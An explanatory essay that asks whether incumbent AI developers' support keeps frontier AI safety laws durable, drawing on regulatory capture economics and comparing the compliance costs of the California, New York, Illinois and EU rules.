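# Whether Support from Large AI Companies Makes AI Restrictions Last

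## The claim that large AI companies will keep AI rules alive

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) cover many things, from hiring software to faked intimate images. Newer laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union included duties for these companies in its 2024 AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois enacted similar laws in 2025 and 2026. The legislature that passed a rule can repeal or postpone it, or cut the budget of the agency that enforces it, and a higher level of government can override it.

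One argument holds that the largest AI companies will oppose repealing AI rules. Complying with a safety law takes lawyers, engineers and sometimes outside testers. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford this, while a start-up may have to choose between paying for compliance and building its next model. The law then gives the large company a regulatory moat, a competitive advantage that exists because compliance costs its rivals proportionally more. This gives the company a reason to defend the law. If the argument is right, people who want lasting limits on AI can expect help from the companies that the limits cover.

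In this argument, a restriction is a legally binding duty or limit on developing, releasing or using AI. Restrictions range from an obligation to publish a document to an outright ban, but do not include voluntary promises. An incumbent is a company already established at the front of a market. In AI, that means a frontier developer, which trains models at or near the highest current capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

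### The four premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI restrictions burden smaller rivals more than they burden large developers.
2. Large developers therefore support the restrictions.
3. Their support makes the restrictions last.
4. The restrictions that last still restrict what companies do.

Any of these four premises can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24 percent chance (0.7 to the fourth power). AI rules might also last for a reason unrelated to the companies, such as public fear of the technology.

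Premise 1 concerns cost relative to a company's budget. A large developer may pay more in dollars than a small one and still gain an advantage, because the same bill takes a bigger share of the small company's budget. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar argument on November 30, 2026. He warned that a proposed safety threshold, based on the amount of computation behind a model, could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). However, a law can exempt small companies. California's legislature declared that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If an exemption works, only the incumbents pay,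 which is the reverse of premise 1.

The word "therefore" makes premise 2 a claim about why companies support AI rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, as the Daily Herald reported, but their support alone does not show their motive. A company may back a rule because its leaders believe the danger is real, or because they expect a harsher rule if this one fails. A company may also oppose a rule that would help it against its rivals, if the rule would slow its own releases too much. A record of which rules companies endorsed or opposed therefore cannot establish premise 2 or fully refute it.

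Premise 3 requires the company to defend the rule when somebody attacks it, perhaps years after endorsing the bill, and its support has to change the outcome. Anthropic's example shows why this can't be assumed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of California's bill, lists the company among the supporters. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that a year later Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would override the California law and those of New York and Illinois, though the company said after criticism that it would revise that part.

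Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook, because "the law is still in force" sounds like success to anyone who wanted the law.

### Lasting is one thing, restricting another

A rule is durable if it survives attempts to repeal, delay, override or defund it, so a rule that nobody has attacked does not count, however old it is. It can also be unclear what has survived. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, then in March 2026 signed an amendment that formally repealed the original text and replaced it. The act kept its name, but judging its durability requires comparing the two texts.

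A hollow rule is one that stays in force but no longer changes what the regulated companies do.

An invented example shows how a rule can last without having much effect. Suppose a country has five frontier developers and adopts two rules on the same day. Under the plan rule, each developer must write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. Under the testing rule, no developer may release a model until a government laboratory has tested it. In the first year, the companies do some real work to comply with the plan rule. By the third, every company has rewritten its plan to describe what its staff would do anyway, and compliance takes two employees a few weeks. No company sees any point in lobbying against the rule. Ten years later, this hollow rule is still law, so it is durable by most people's standards.

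The testing rule, by contrast, delays each company's main release by four months and blocks one model altogether. The developers and their customers complain, and a finance minister worries about foreign competitors. Parliament repeals the rule after eighteen months, but in that time the rule may have changed more behaviour than the plan rule did in a decade.

The plan rule lasted because it had stopped hurting anyone, whereas in premise 3 a rule lasts because companies that profit from it actively protect it. A researcher who only counted surviving rules could not distinguish the two cases and would probably overestimate how much the companies helped.

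It is also hard to tell whether a rule is hollow, because nobody can observe what companies would have done without it. When California's legislature made publishing safety frameworks compulsory, it found that the major developers were already doing so voluntarily, so the law presumably changed little for them at first. But a rule that copies current practice may still constrain companies later. Under this law, a developer that wants to stop publishing cannot lawfully do so. However, the law allows a developer to rewrite its own framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company could lawfully loosen its standards.

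### What a rule can demand

Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system for advanced models.

Disclosure duties require a company to publish or report facts about its models and safety practices, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

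In outside evaluation, an independent evaluator tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices. How much this restricts the developer depends on who picks and pays the evaluator and whether a bad result has consequences.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It can replace state rules with a federal one, or remove them and put little in their place. In 2026, two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act that contained a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But by early December, Hashim and colleagues note, none of the three main frontier bills under discussion would preempt stronger state laws.

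### The main laws

The three state laws share most of their vocabulary. Each defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each targets catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

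California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires similar documents and faster incident reports. It also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the administrative costs.

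Illinois's SB 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, imposes much the same duties and also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The developer hires and pays the auditor but may not hold a financial interest in it.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, give information to the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents.

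| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing that a large developer needs in order to operate | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
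| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Highest civil penalty for breaching the main duties | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the three states licenses models. The filings in New York and Illinois are a little like licences, since a company may not operate without one, but they require names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the statutes set no safety test for models.

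California's law also doesn't set a safety standard. Companies must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the law prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, and called its approach "very light-touch." To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The legislature passed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Any study of how long AI rules last therefore leaves out stricter proposals that never became law.

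The sample is also very small. Of the three state laws, only California's had taken effect by early December 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws have therefore not yet restricted anyone, though opponents can attack a law before it takes effect, which partly tests whether it will last.

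As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal frontier safety statute. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) complain in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the federal government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries.

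Federal oversight does exist, though. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as effectively formalising what the Trump administration already does. Such arrangements may restrict companies more than any state disclosure law, but they are easier to undo because a president can drop an executive policy without asking Congress to repeal anything.

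### Who has a stake

The argument depends on support from incumbent frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies do not always agree with one another, and they are only part of the industry. Anthropic backed SB 53, but two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

Open-weight developers, such as China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, release models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once the parameters are public, the developer cannot recall them, so a rule that assumes continuing control over a model can burden these companies more than those that keep their models on their own servers. Some open-weight developers are small and others belong to very large firms, so the category overlaps only partly with that of small rivals.

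Some investors, such as venture capital funds with many young AI companies, have reason to fear restrictions that protect large AI companies from competition, while shareholders in frontier developers may profit from them.

Safety advocates, such as SB 53's sponsors Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, want the restrictions for their own sake. The argument is partly strategic for them, since a coalition with large developers may help a law survive but may also mean losing the provisions that would have made it effective.

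Governments write and enforce the rules, and sometimes cancel one another's. Congress, for example, can override a law that a state passed while Congress waited. Pressure from industry leaders does not guarantee new rules either. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, describes technology executives in September 2026 calling for rules that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to pass.

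## Why a company may want to be regulated

Economists tried to explain why companies ask for regulation long before AI executives asked for it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. In the 1960s, many economists had still assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public.

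### How a small group outbids a large one

Stigler's argument starts from governments' power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can try to use this power to get four things: subsidies, limits on new competitors, officially fixed prices, and rules on related products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread).

Companies already in a market may prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then claim a share of it, while limits on entry keep the gains with the existing companies. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners had import quotas, which cost the public $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to them. He proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The board that regulated American airlines,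 for example, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Voters put up with rules that benefit companies at their expense because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule makes 50 million customers pay $4 more a year, while five companies gain $30 million a year each. The customers lose $200 million in total and the companies gain only $150 million, so an informed public would vote the rule down. But few people would study a rule to save $4, and elections cover hundreds of other issues. Each company can spend millions on lobbying and still come out ahead, so a legislator who opposes the rule angers five companies and gains very few votes.

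Stigler also guessed that concentrated industries can put more into such campaigns, since a company in an industry with many companies is tempted to let others pay. Frontier AI is concentrated, with only a few developers. But organised customers can oppose these campaigns. Stigler found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population were later to license veterinarians, whose customers are livestock farmers. Many of the frontier developers' customers are large businesses with their own lobbyists.

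Stigler's own evidence was thin. In the early 1930s, states where railways had shorter hauls, and so faced more competition from trucks, set stricter weight limits for trucks. Stigler took this as a sign of railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, say that states with long rail hauls may have allowed heavier trucks because they had fewer people for the trucks to endanger. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the limits in Texas and Louisiana. Trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while trucks that served only one could carry 14,000. Stigler himself called the results of his other test, on the licensing of occupations, "not robust."

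### Why no group gets everything

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model and in doing so corrected it. Sam Peltzman imagined a politician who wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who gain from a rule. The net probability that someone who gains will support the politician is f, and the net probability that someone who loses will oppose the politician is h. Larger gains per person raise f, and larger losses raise h. Spreading the gains over more people therefore adds potential supporters but gives each less reason to support the politician.

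Suppose a politician sets the price in a regulated market. When the price is low, raising it a little adds a lot to producers' profits, so the politician won't push it all the way down if profits win any support. Close to the price that would maximise profits, another small increase adds almost nothing to them, but customers still resent it. The politician therefore stops short of that price, unless customers' anger loses no votes at all. The price settles where one more dollar of profit would win as much support as a price cut that costs producers a dollar.

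In Peltzman's model, regulation can also benefit some customers, because a politician may subsidise them to win their votes. Stigler's theory could not explain why regulators made electric utilities charge customers 500 miles from the grid the same rate as customers next door to it, according to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*. Peltzman's model can explain this as a subsidy to one group of customers.

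Small companies also have votes and political allies. Stigler noticed that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and that the percentage fell as refineries got larger. The three state AI laws spare smaller developers the heavier duties, so they look more like this kind of compromise between large and small companies than like a barrier that large companies designed to keep out competitors.

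The balance Peltzman describes between producers and consumers can also shift after a rule passes. He expected regulation to favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in expansions. A company that helps to create a rule therefore can't count on the rule continuing to favour it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Moral arguments play little part in either model, although politicians rarely defend a rule by saying that it will raise someone's profits. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added moral arguments to the explanation. Yandle had gone to work in 1976 for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome an economist who wanted to remove costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed.

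Yandle's example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such a law on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because they have no legal competitors for one day a week. Regulators are content too, because the law is easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle wrote that the Baptists give politicians a public reason to vote for the law. They also watch whether the authorities enforce it, so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers provide money. Yandle thought that neither group could succeed alone. But according to a Cato Institute article on the theory, either group might get a law passed by itself, though it would be less likely to succeed than the two together, and the bootleggers would have a better chance than the Baptists.

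The Baptists and the bootleggers do not need to conspire, or even meet, as long as the same vote pleases both. The Baptists can say exactly what they believe while the bootleggers stay silent. The theory therefore does not imply that safety advocates are tools of the AI companies. An advocate can be honest even if a company profits from the law the advocate wants, and the company's profit does not weaken the advocate's evidence.

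Yandle's theory also predicts what a rule will look like. Bootleggers want the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales. They would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, which many Baptists might prefer, because it would take away the bootleggers' customers. Yandle therefore looked for details that suggest industry support, such as stricter standards for new factories than for existing ones. In AI, the equivalent would be a costly approval process for new models that exempts those already on sale. A cap on the size of the largest models would fit the theory poorly, since it would mainly hurt the leading companies.

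Yandle also came close to the premise that company support makes rules last in his 1999 article, where he wrote that "durable" social regulation develops when both groups demand it. But in his 1983 article he listed several things that can end a company's demand for a rule, including new technology, changes in costs and new information. One of his cases was AT&T's telephone monopoly, which became less valuable to the company when microwave and satellite technology opened up profitable businesses that regulation barred it from entering. AI technology is changing much faster than telephony did. Even the Sunday closing laws are weak evidence that such rules last, since Yandle ended the 1983 article by remarking that saloons were by then usually open on Sundays.

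### Yandle on Sam Altman's licence

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to set up a federal regulator for AI. Developers whose work passed "a certain scale of capabilities" would need a licence, which the regulator could later revoke (quoted in Wheeler, 2023).

Yandle applied his theory to this testimony in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason in June 2024. He saw Altman as playing both parts. Altman's warnings about danger were the Baptist's appeal, which Yandle said "may well be altruistic—who can know?" But OpenAI could also gain a first-mover advantage by helping to write the standards for everyone else, which made Altman a potential bootlegger. Yandle noted that Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too. He expected AI regulation to consist of endless consultation between companies and officials, including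 "sandboxes" in which companies try out new products under supervision and see what their competitors are developing.

The economist Joshua Gans described how a licence could protect OpenAI. A successful start-up would have to either go through the licensing process or sell itself to a company that already had a licence. Since the licensing process would be unpleasant, OpenAI could probably buy the start-up at a good price.

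OpenAI could plausibly have gained in these ways, but that doesn't show that it expected to, or that Altman would have testified differently otherwise. The incumbents also disagreed with one another. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that IBM's Christina Montgomery defended a more conventional approach at the same hearing. Altman's proposed licensing threshold would have exempted developers far below it, but a strong challenger would have needed a licence at about the time it became a threat to OpenAI. Congress has not created the agency, so the episode can't show whether this kind of coalition makes a rule last.

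### Five motives for supporting a rule

Yandle's bootleggers support a rule because it keeps competitors away. An AI company might support regulation for the same reason, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that this strategy is especially tempting in AI because five or six competitors have traded the technical lead back and forth, with about ten more close behind. Companies can also have at least four other motives.

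A company may support regulation to avoid a harsher rule. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal," yet it satisfied the public and protected the railways against hostile legislation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have relied too heavily on this letter. It is one interested lawyer's prediction and doesn't prove that the commission behaved that way, but it is unusually clear evidence of motive. A company can also try to avoid rules without supporting any. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

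A company may also want a rule that requires a restraint it would like to adopt but can't afford unless its competitors adopt it too. Suppose two developers are each considering three months of extra testing. If both test, each ends up $30 million better off than if neither does, because an accident at one company would scare customers away from both. If only one tests, it loses $200 million and its rival gains $150 million. Each company does better financially by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so neither tests. A law that forces both to test makes both better off. The law works only if it covers every serious competitor, including foreign ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that governments will probably accept long-term restraint on AI only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same.

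A company may also want regulation for the public trust or legal protection it can bring. A government certificate may reassure customers more than the company's own promises, and it may help in court. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, developers would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models.

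Finally, a company's leaders may want regulation because they sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. This motive may be weak. *The Closing Window* argues that AI companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from it, so these companies will probably lobby against restraint. Sincere fear can also lead a company to oppose a rule, for example if its leaders think the world is safer when they build the most powerful models instead of somebody more careless.

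The table sets out what each motive would lead a company to do, and what would end its support.

| Motive | Conduct to expect | Support ends when |
|---|---|---|
| A moat against rivals | Asks for costly approval steps; opposes exemptions for smaller developers; wants lenient treatment of models already on sale | Rivals can easily afford to comply, or the rule slows the company more than it slows them |
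| Avoiding a harsher rule | Fights strict bills, then endorses a milder one; asks for the mild law to override stricter ones | The threat of a stricter rule fades |
| Binding competitors to a shared restraint | Wants the same duty for every close competitor and accepts inspection of itself; offers to go first if others promise to follow | An important competitor escapes the rule or cheats |
| Public trust or legal protection | Asks for certificates or limits on lawsuits; advertises its compliance | Courts or legislators remove the protection, or a scandal makes the certificate worthless |
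| Belief in the danger | Supports rules that cost it more than its rivals; keeps up the practice where no law requires it | Its leaders change their minds or leave, or investors overrule them |

Endorsing a mild disclosure law fits all five motives, so a company's response to a provision that would cost it money and spare its rivals is more informative. A company that fights for such a provision is probably not after a moat. Opposition to exemptions is harder to interpret, because a company that wants a moat would oppose exempting small start-ups, but a company that wants shared restraint would also object if the exemption covered a close competitor. If a company asked for a rule before anyone had proposed a stricter one, it is less likely to have been trying to avoid stricter regulation.

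People within one company can also support regulation for different reasons. A founder who is worried about AI and a lobbyist who wants to prevent a tougher bill can sign the same letter, but may disagree about regulation a year later, when the tougher bill has failed.

The R Street Institute concedes that companies may share the advocates' concerns, but says the results are the same either way. That is true of a small developer's immediate costs, which don't depend on OpenAI's motives, but not of how long the rule will last. A company that backed a law only to prevent a harsher one has little reason to defend it once that threat has passed, whereas a company that wanted protection from competitors will defend the law for as long as it provides that protection.

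### Nearly every rule benefits somebody

The main weakness of the theory is that most rules benefit some company, whether or not that company is the reason for the rule. Fire codes benefit companies that make sprinklers, for example, but few people would conclude that those companies are the reason cities have fire codes. Stigler made this weakness worse in a later version of his essay by advising researchers to infer a law's true purpose from its actual effects.

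Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows mathematically why this advice can mislead. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter modelled an agency that approves new drugs and wants to protect its reputation for safety. No company in the model has political influence or better products than the others. The agency watches a drug's harm accumulate in trials over time t:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

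Here μ is the drug's true danger, which the agency can't observe directly, and σz(t) is random noise. Waiting gives the agency more data and a better estimate of μ. The agency approves the drug only when the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting for more information.

Large, established companies still do better in this model. The agency already knows a company that has submitted many drugs, so it has less to learn and decides sooner, even if the company's safety record is below average. The agency also approves the first drug for a disease faster than later ones, even if those are better, because patients press hardest when they have no treatment. Delay also hurts a start-up more than a company with other products to sell. If governments tested AI models before release, established AI companies could gain the same advantages even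 if the officials were honest. A testing laboratory that had already tested ten OpenAI models would probably need less time for the eleventh than for a newcomer's first.

The same problem affects claims about why rules survive. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to the workplace cotton dust standard once they complied with it. He wrote that the cost of compliance presumably now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have been stable for other reasons, such as inertia, public support, or the many points at which American institutions can block a change in the law.

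Governments also regularly pass rules that companies oppose, and a 2021 retrospective in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, calls such cases too numerous to ignore. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, wrote in ProMarket that industry support is often neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule. In 2014, the government required car companies to install rearview cameras, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year, despite their strenuous opposition. Industry support may also fail to save a rule. Carrigan and Coglianese note that the American deregulation of airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s was hard to reconcile with Stigler's emphasis on regulation as a barrier to entry.

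To show that a company's support mattered, a researcher would need evidence of influence, such as a clause that legislators added at the company's request or votes that changed after it lobbied. Even a rule that a company influenced might be a good one. Sunstein gives the example of airlines that already offer certain passenger protections and want the government to require all airlines to offer them, so that competitors can't undercut those airlines by offering less. Those airlines would benefit from the rule, and passengers might too. Whether the rule is worth having depends on its total costs and benefits. Likewise, an AI testing law that enriched OpenAI could be worthwhile if it prevented a serious accident, but it could waste money if the tests found nothing.

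## Whether AI rules cost small developers more than large ones

A company can earn more under a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by enough. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out when this happens and compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until a smaller rival gives up. The large company sells more than its rival, so it loses more, and it profits only if the rival eventually leaves. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs sells less. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard might shut out rivals while costing the large company almost nothing.

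In their model, one large company with low costs sets the price, and many small companies each produce until another unit would cost more than it sells for. When a rule raises the small companies' costs, they produce less, and the price rises even if the large company sells exactly what it sold before. The large company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, the condition is:

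ΔMC ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × r)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small companies' cost of making one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the large company's average cost. The large company's market share is s. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy d percent less and the small companies offer r percent more.

Suppose the large company has 60 percent of the market, d is 1 and r is 2. The bracket is then 2.25, so a rule that adds $9 to the small companies' cost per unit raises the price by $4. The large company profits as long as the rule costs it less than $4 a unit. If customers can easily go elsewhere and d is 4, the price rises by only $1.50. This matters in AI because some customers could switch to a foreign or downloadable model that the rule doesn't cover.

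### Most AI compliance costs are fixed

The formula covers costs that grow with output, such as wages. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples was an industry-wide wage agreement that hurt small companies more because they used more labour and less machinery. But writing a safety framework costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Hviid and Olczak (2015) modelled this second kind of cost in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*. They found that a company can gain from raising everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more, but only if the increase forces a rival out or keeps one from entering. They also showed that raising fixed costs just enough to remove one competitor is profitable in most standard models of competition between a few companies.

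This invented example shows why a company gains from a rule that raises everyone's fixed costs only if the rule drives out a rival. Suppose that, before fixed costs, each company in a market earns $5 million a year if there are four companies, $10 million if there are three, and $25 million if there are two. Fixed costs are $6 million a year, so the market has room for three companies, and each keeps $4 million. If a new rule raises fixed costs to $10 million, three companies would each make no profit, so one has no reason to stay. Once it leaves, the other two keep $15 million each. But if the rule raises fixed costs only to $9 million, all three companies stay and each keeps $1 million, so a company that lobbied for the rule loses $3 million a year.

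If every developer can afford a rule's fixed compliance cost, even the largest company bears that cost without gaining an advantage. Such a rule protects an incumbent only if it removes a competitor that would otherwise take some of its business.

### The arithmetic of a $5 million duty

A hypothetical law costs every AI developer $5 million a year, whatever its size. The largest developer in this example is Anthropic, which reportedly had revenue of $65 billion a year at its recent pace. That figure comes from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, cited in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

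| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone pays | Cost as a share of revenue if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| Challenger | Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| Start-up | $5 million | 100% | 0% |

If everyone pays, the law puts the start-up out of business and barely affects the incumbent. The exemption reverses the burden between those two, because the start-up no longer has to pay. It doesn't help the challenger, whose burden as a share of revenue is about 130 times the incumbent's.

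The exemption also makes the amount owed jump at $500 million in revenue. A developer with revenue of $499 million owes nothing, but at $501 million it owes $5 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in sales to earn that back, so it would be better off stopping at $500 million than growing to $510 million.

Companies are less likely to cluster below such a threshold in AI than in a slow-growing industry, where they might well do so. A developer whose revenue triples every year grows from $500 million to $525 million in about 16 days, and few investors would want it to give up that growth to save $5 million. Anthropic's reported run rate was more than seven times what it had been at the end of 2025.

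The result for the incumbent hardly depends on the invented figure. Even at $50 million a year, the law would cost it less than 0.1 percent of revenue. The figure matters much more for the challenger, because $500,000 would be 0.1 percent of its revenue and $50 million would be 10 percent.

### Where the laws draw their lines

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three American state laws. They resemble the last column of the table, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model does so once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and it has no revenue test. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could exceed that threshold and owe the full set of duties,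 so for such a company the European law is closer to the column in which everyone pays.

Developers that pass the computing test but not the revenue test still have some duties in the American states. In California they must publish a transparency report, which covers a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York requires a similar report and notice of critical safety incidents, but in the New York State Senate's text, the fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers. These duties are unlikely to stop any developer, because filling in a page of basic facts about a model would take an employee an afternoon.

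The cost of the heavier duties is harder to estimate. Some cost the incumbents very little, because they were already publishing safety frameworks before the laws required it, and New York accepts a transparency report within a longer document such as a model card. A challenger that has just passed $500 million may have to build the whole system from scratch. The Illinois audit is probably the most expensive item. The auditor needs staff with experience in frontier model safety and access to unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls. But the law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor until 2028, so any cost estimate is still a guess. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, an earlier stage than the final act, eases the transition a little by giving a developer 90 days after it first qualifies as large.

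New York's charge for administering its law could also fall unevenly. Large developers pay it in "pro rata shares," but the subsection that creates the charge doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and there are five large developers, one with revenue of $500 million and four with $65 billion each. If they split the bill equally, each pays $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of the smallest company's revenue and about 0.003 percent of each larger company's. If they split it by revenue, the smallest company pays about $19,000. The regulators' choice of formula could matter more to a challenger than most of the reporting duties.

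Fines also burden the challenger more than the incumbent. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the challenger's revenue but 0.0015 percent of the incumbent's, so the incumbent could almost treat it as a fee for breaking the rules.

The revenue test is also more generous than the test it replaced in New York. The original RAISE Act used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a $100 million computing-cost test, which legislators added because critics feared that falling prices would bring more developers under the law. A start-up that has raised $2 billion, spent $300 million on computing and sold nothing would meet a spending threshold, but has only the light duties under a revenue test. Incumbents have the most reason to fear this kind of rival,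 and the three laws now exempt it from the heavier duties until its revenue reaches the threshold.

A start-up can lose this protection if a large corporation buys it, because the laws count the revenue of affiliates. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a large supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, because the best-organised companies shape them. The state AI laws do not fit this pattern well on direct costs, since they put nearly all the expense on the largest developers. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's proposals try to do the same. The prospect of compliance costs bankrupting start-ups is therefore unlikely to be why incumbents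 support these laws. A company that supports them to limit competition would have to be thinking of rivals just large enough to be covered, or of stricter laws to come.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions about the computing test that a developer near the threshold would have to answer before it knew whether a law applied. Does the computing used to produce artificial training data count? If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the lost work count twice? Different states may give different answers. Developers also have a reason to keep models just below the threshold, which may lead regulators to investigate how they train them. An incumbent far over the threshold can ignore these issues, but a developer close to it has to pay a lawyer to find out whether the law applies.

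### Companies that use somebody else's model

Most AI companies never train a frontier model. They pay to use one over the internet, adapt one they have downloaded, or run one for customers. The word "developer" covers companies that do very different things, and the same rule may cost some of them much more than others.

A company that builds a product on a frontier developer's model, such as a tool that drafts legal contracts, has no obligations under the three state laws because it has not trained a frontier model. Its costs could still rise if its supplier raised prices. But a fixed compliance cost gives the supplier little reason to raise them as long as its competitors stay the same, because the cost of serving one more request doesn't change. A rule that drove a cheaper supplier out of the market would hurt the company much more.

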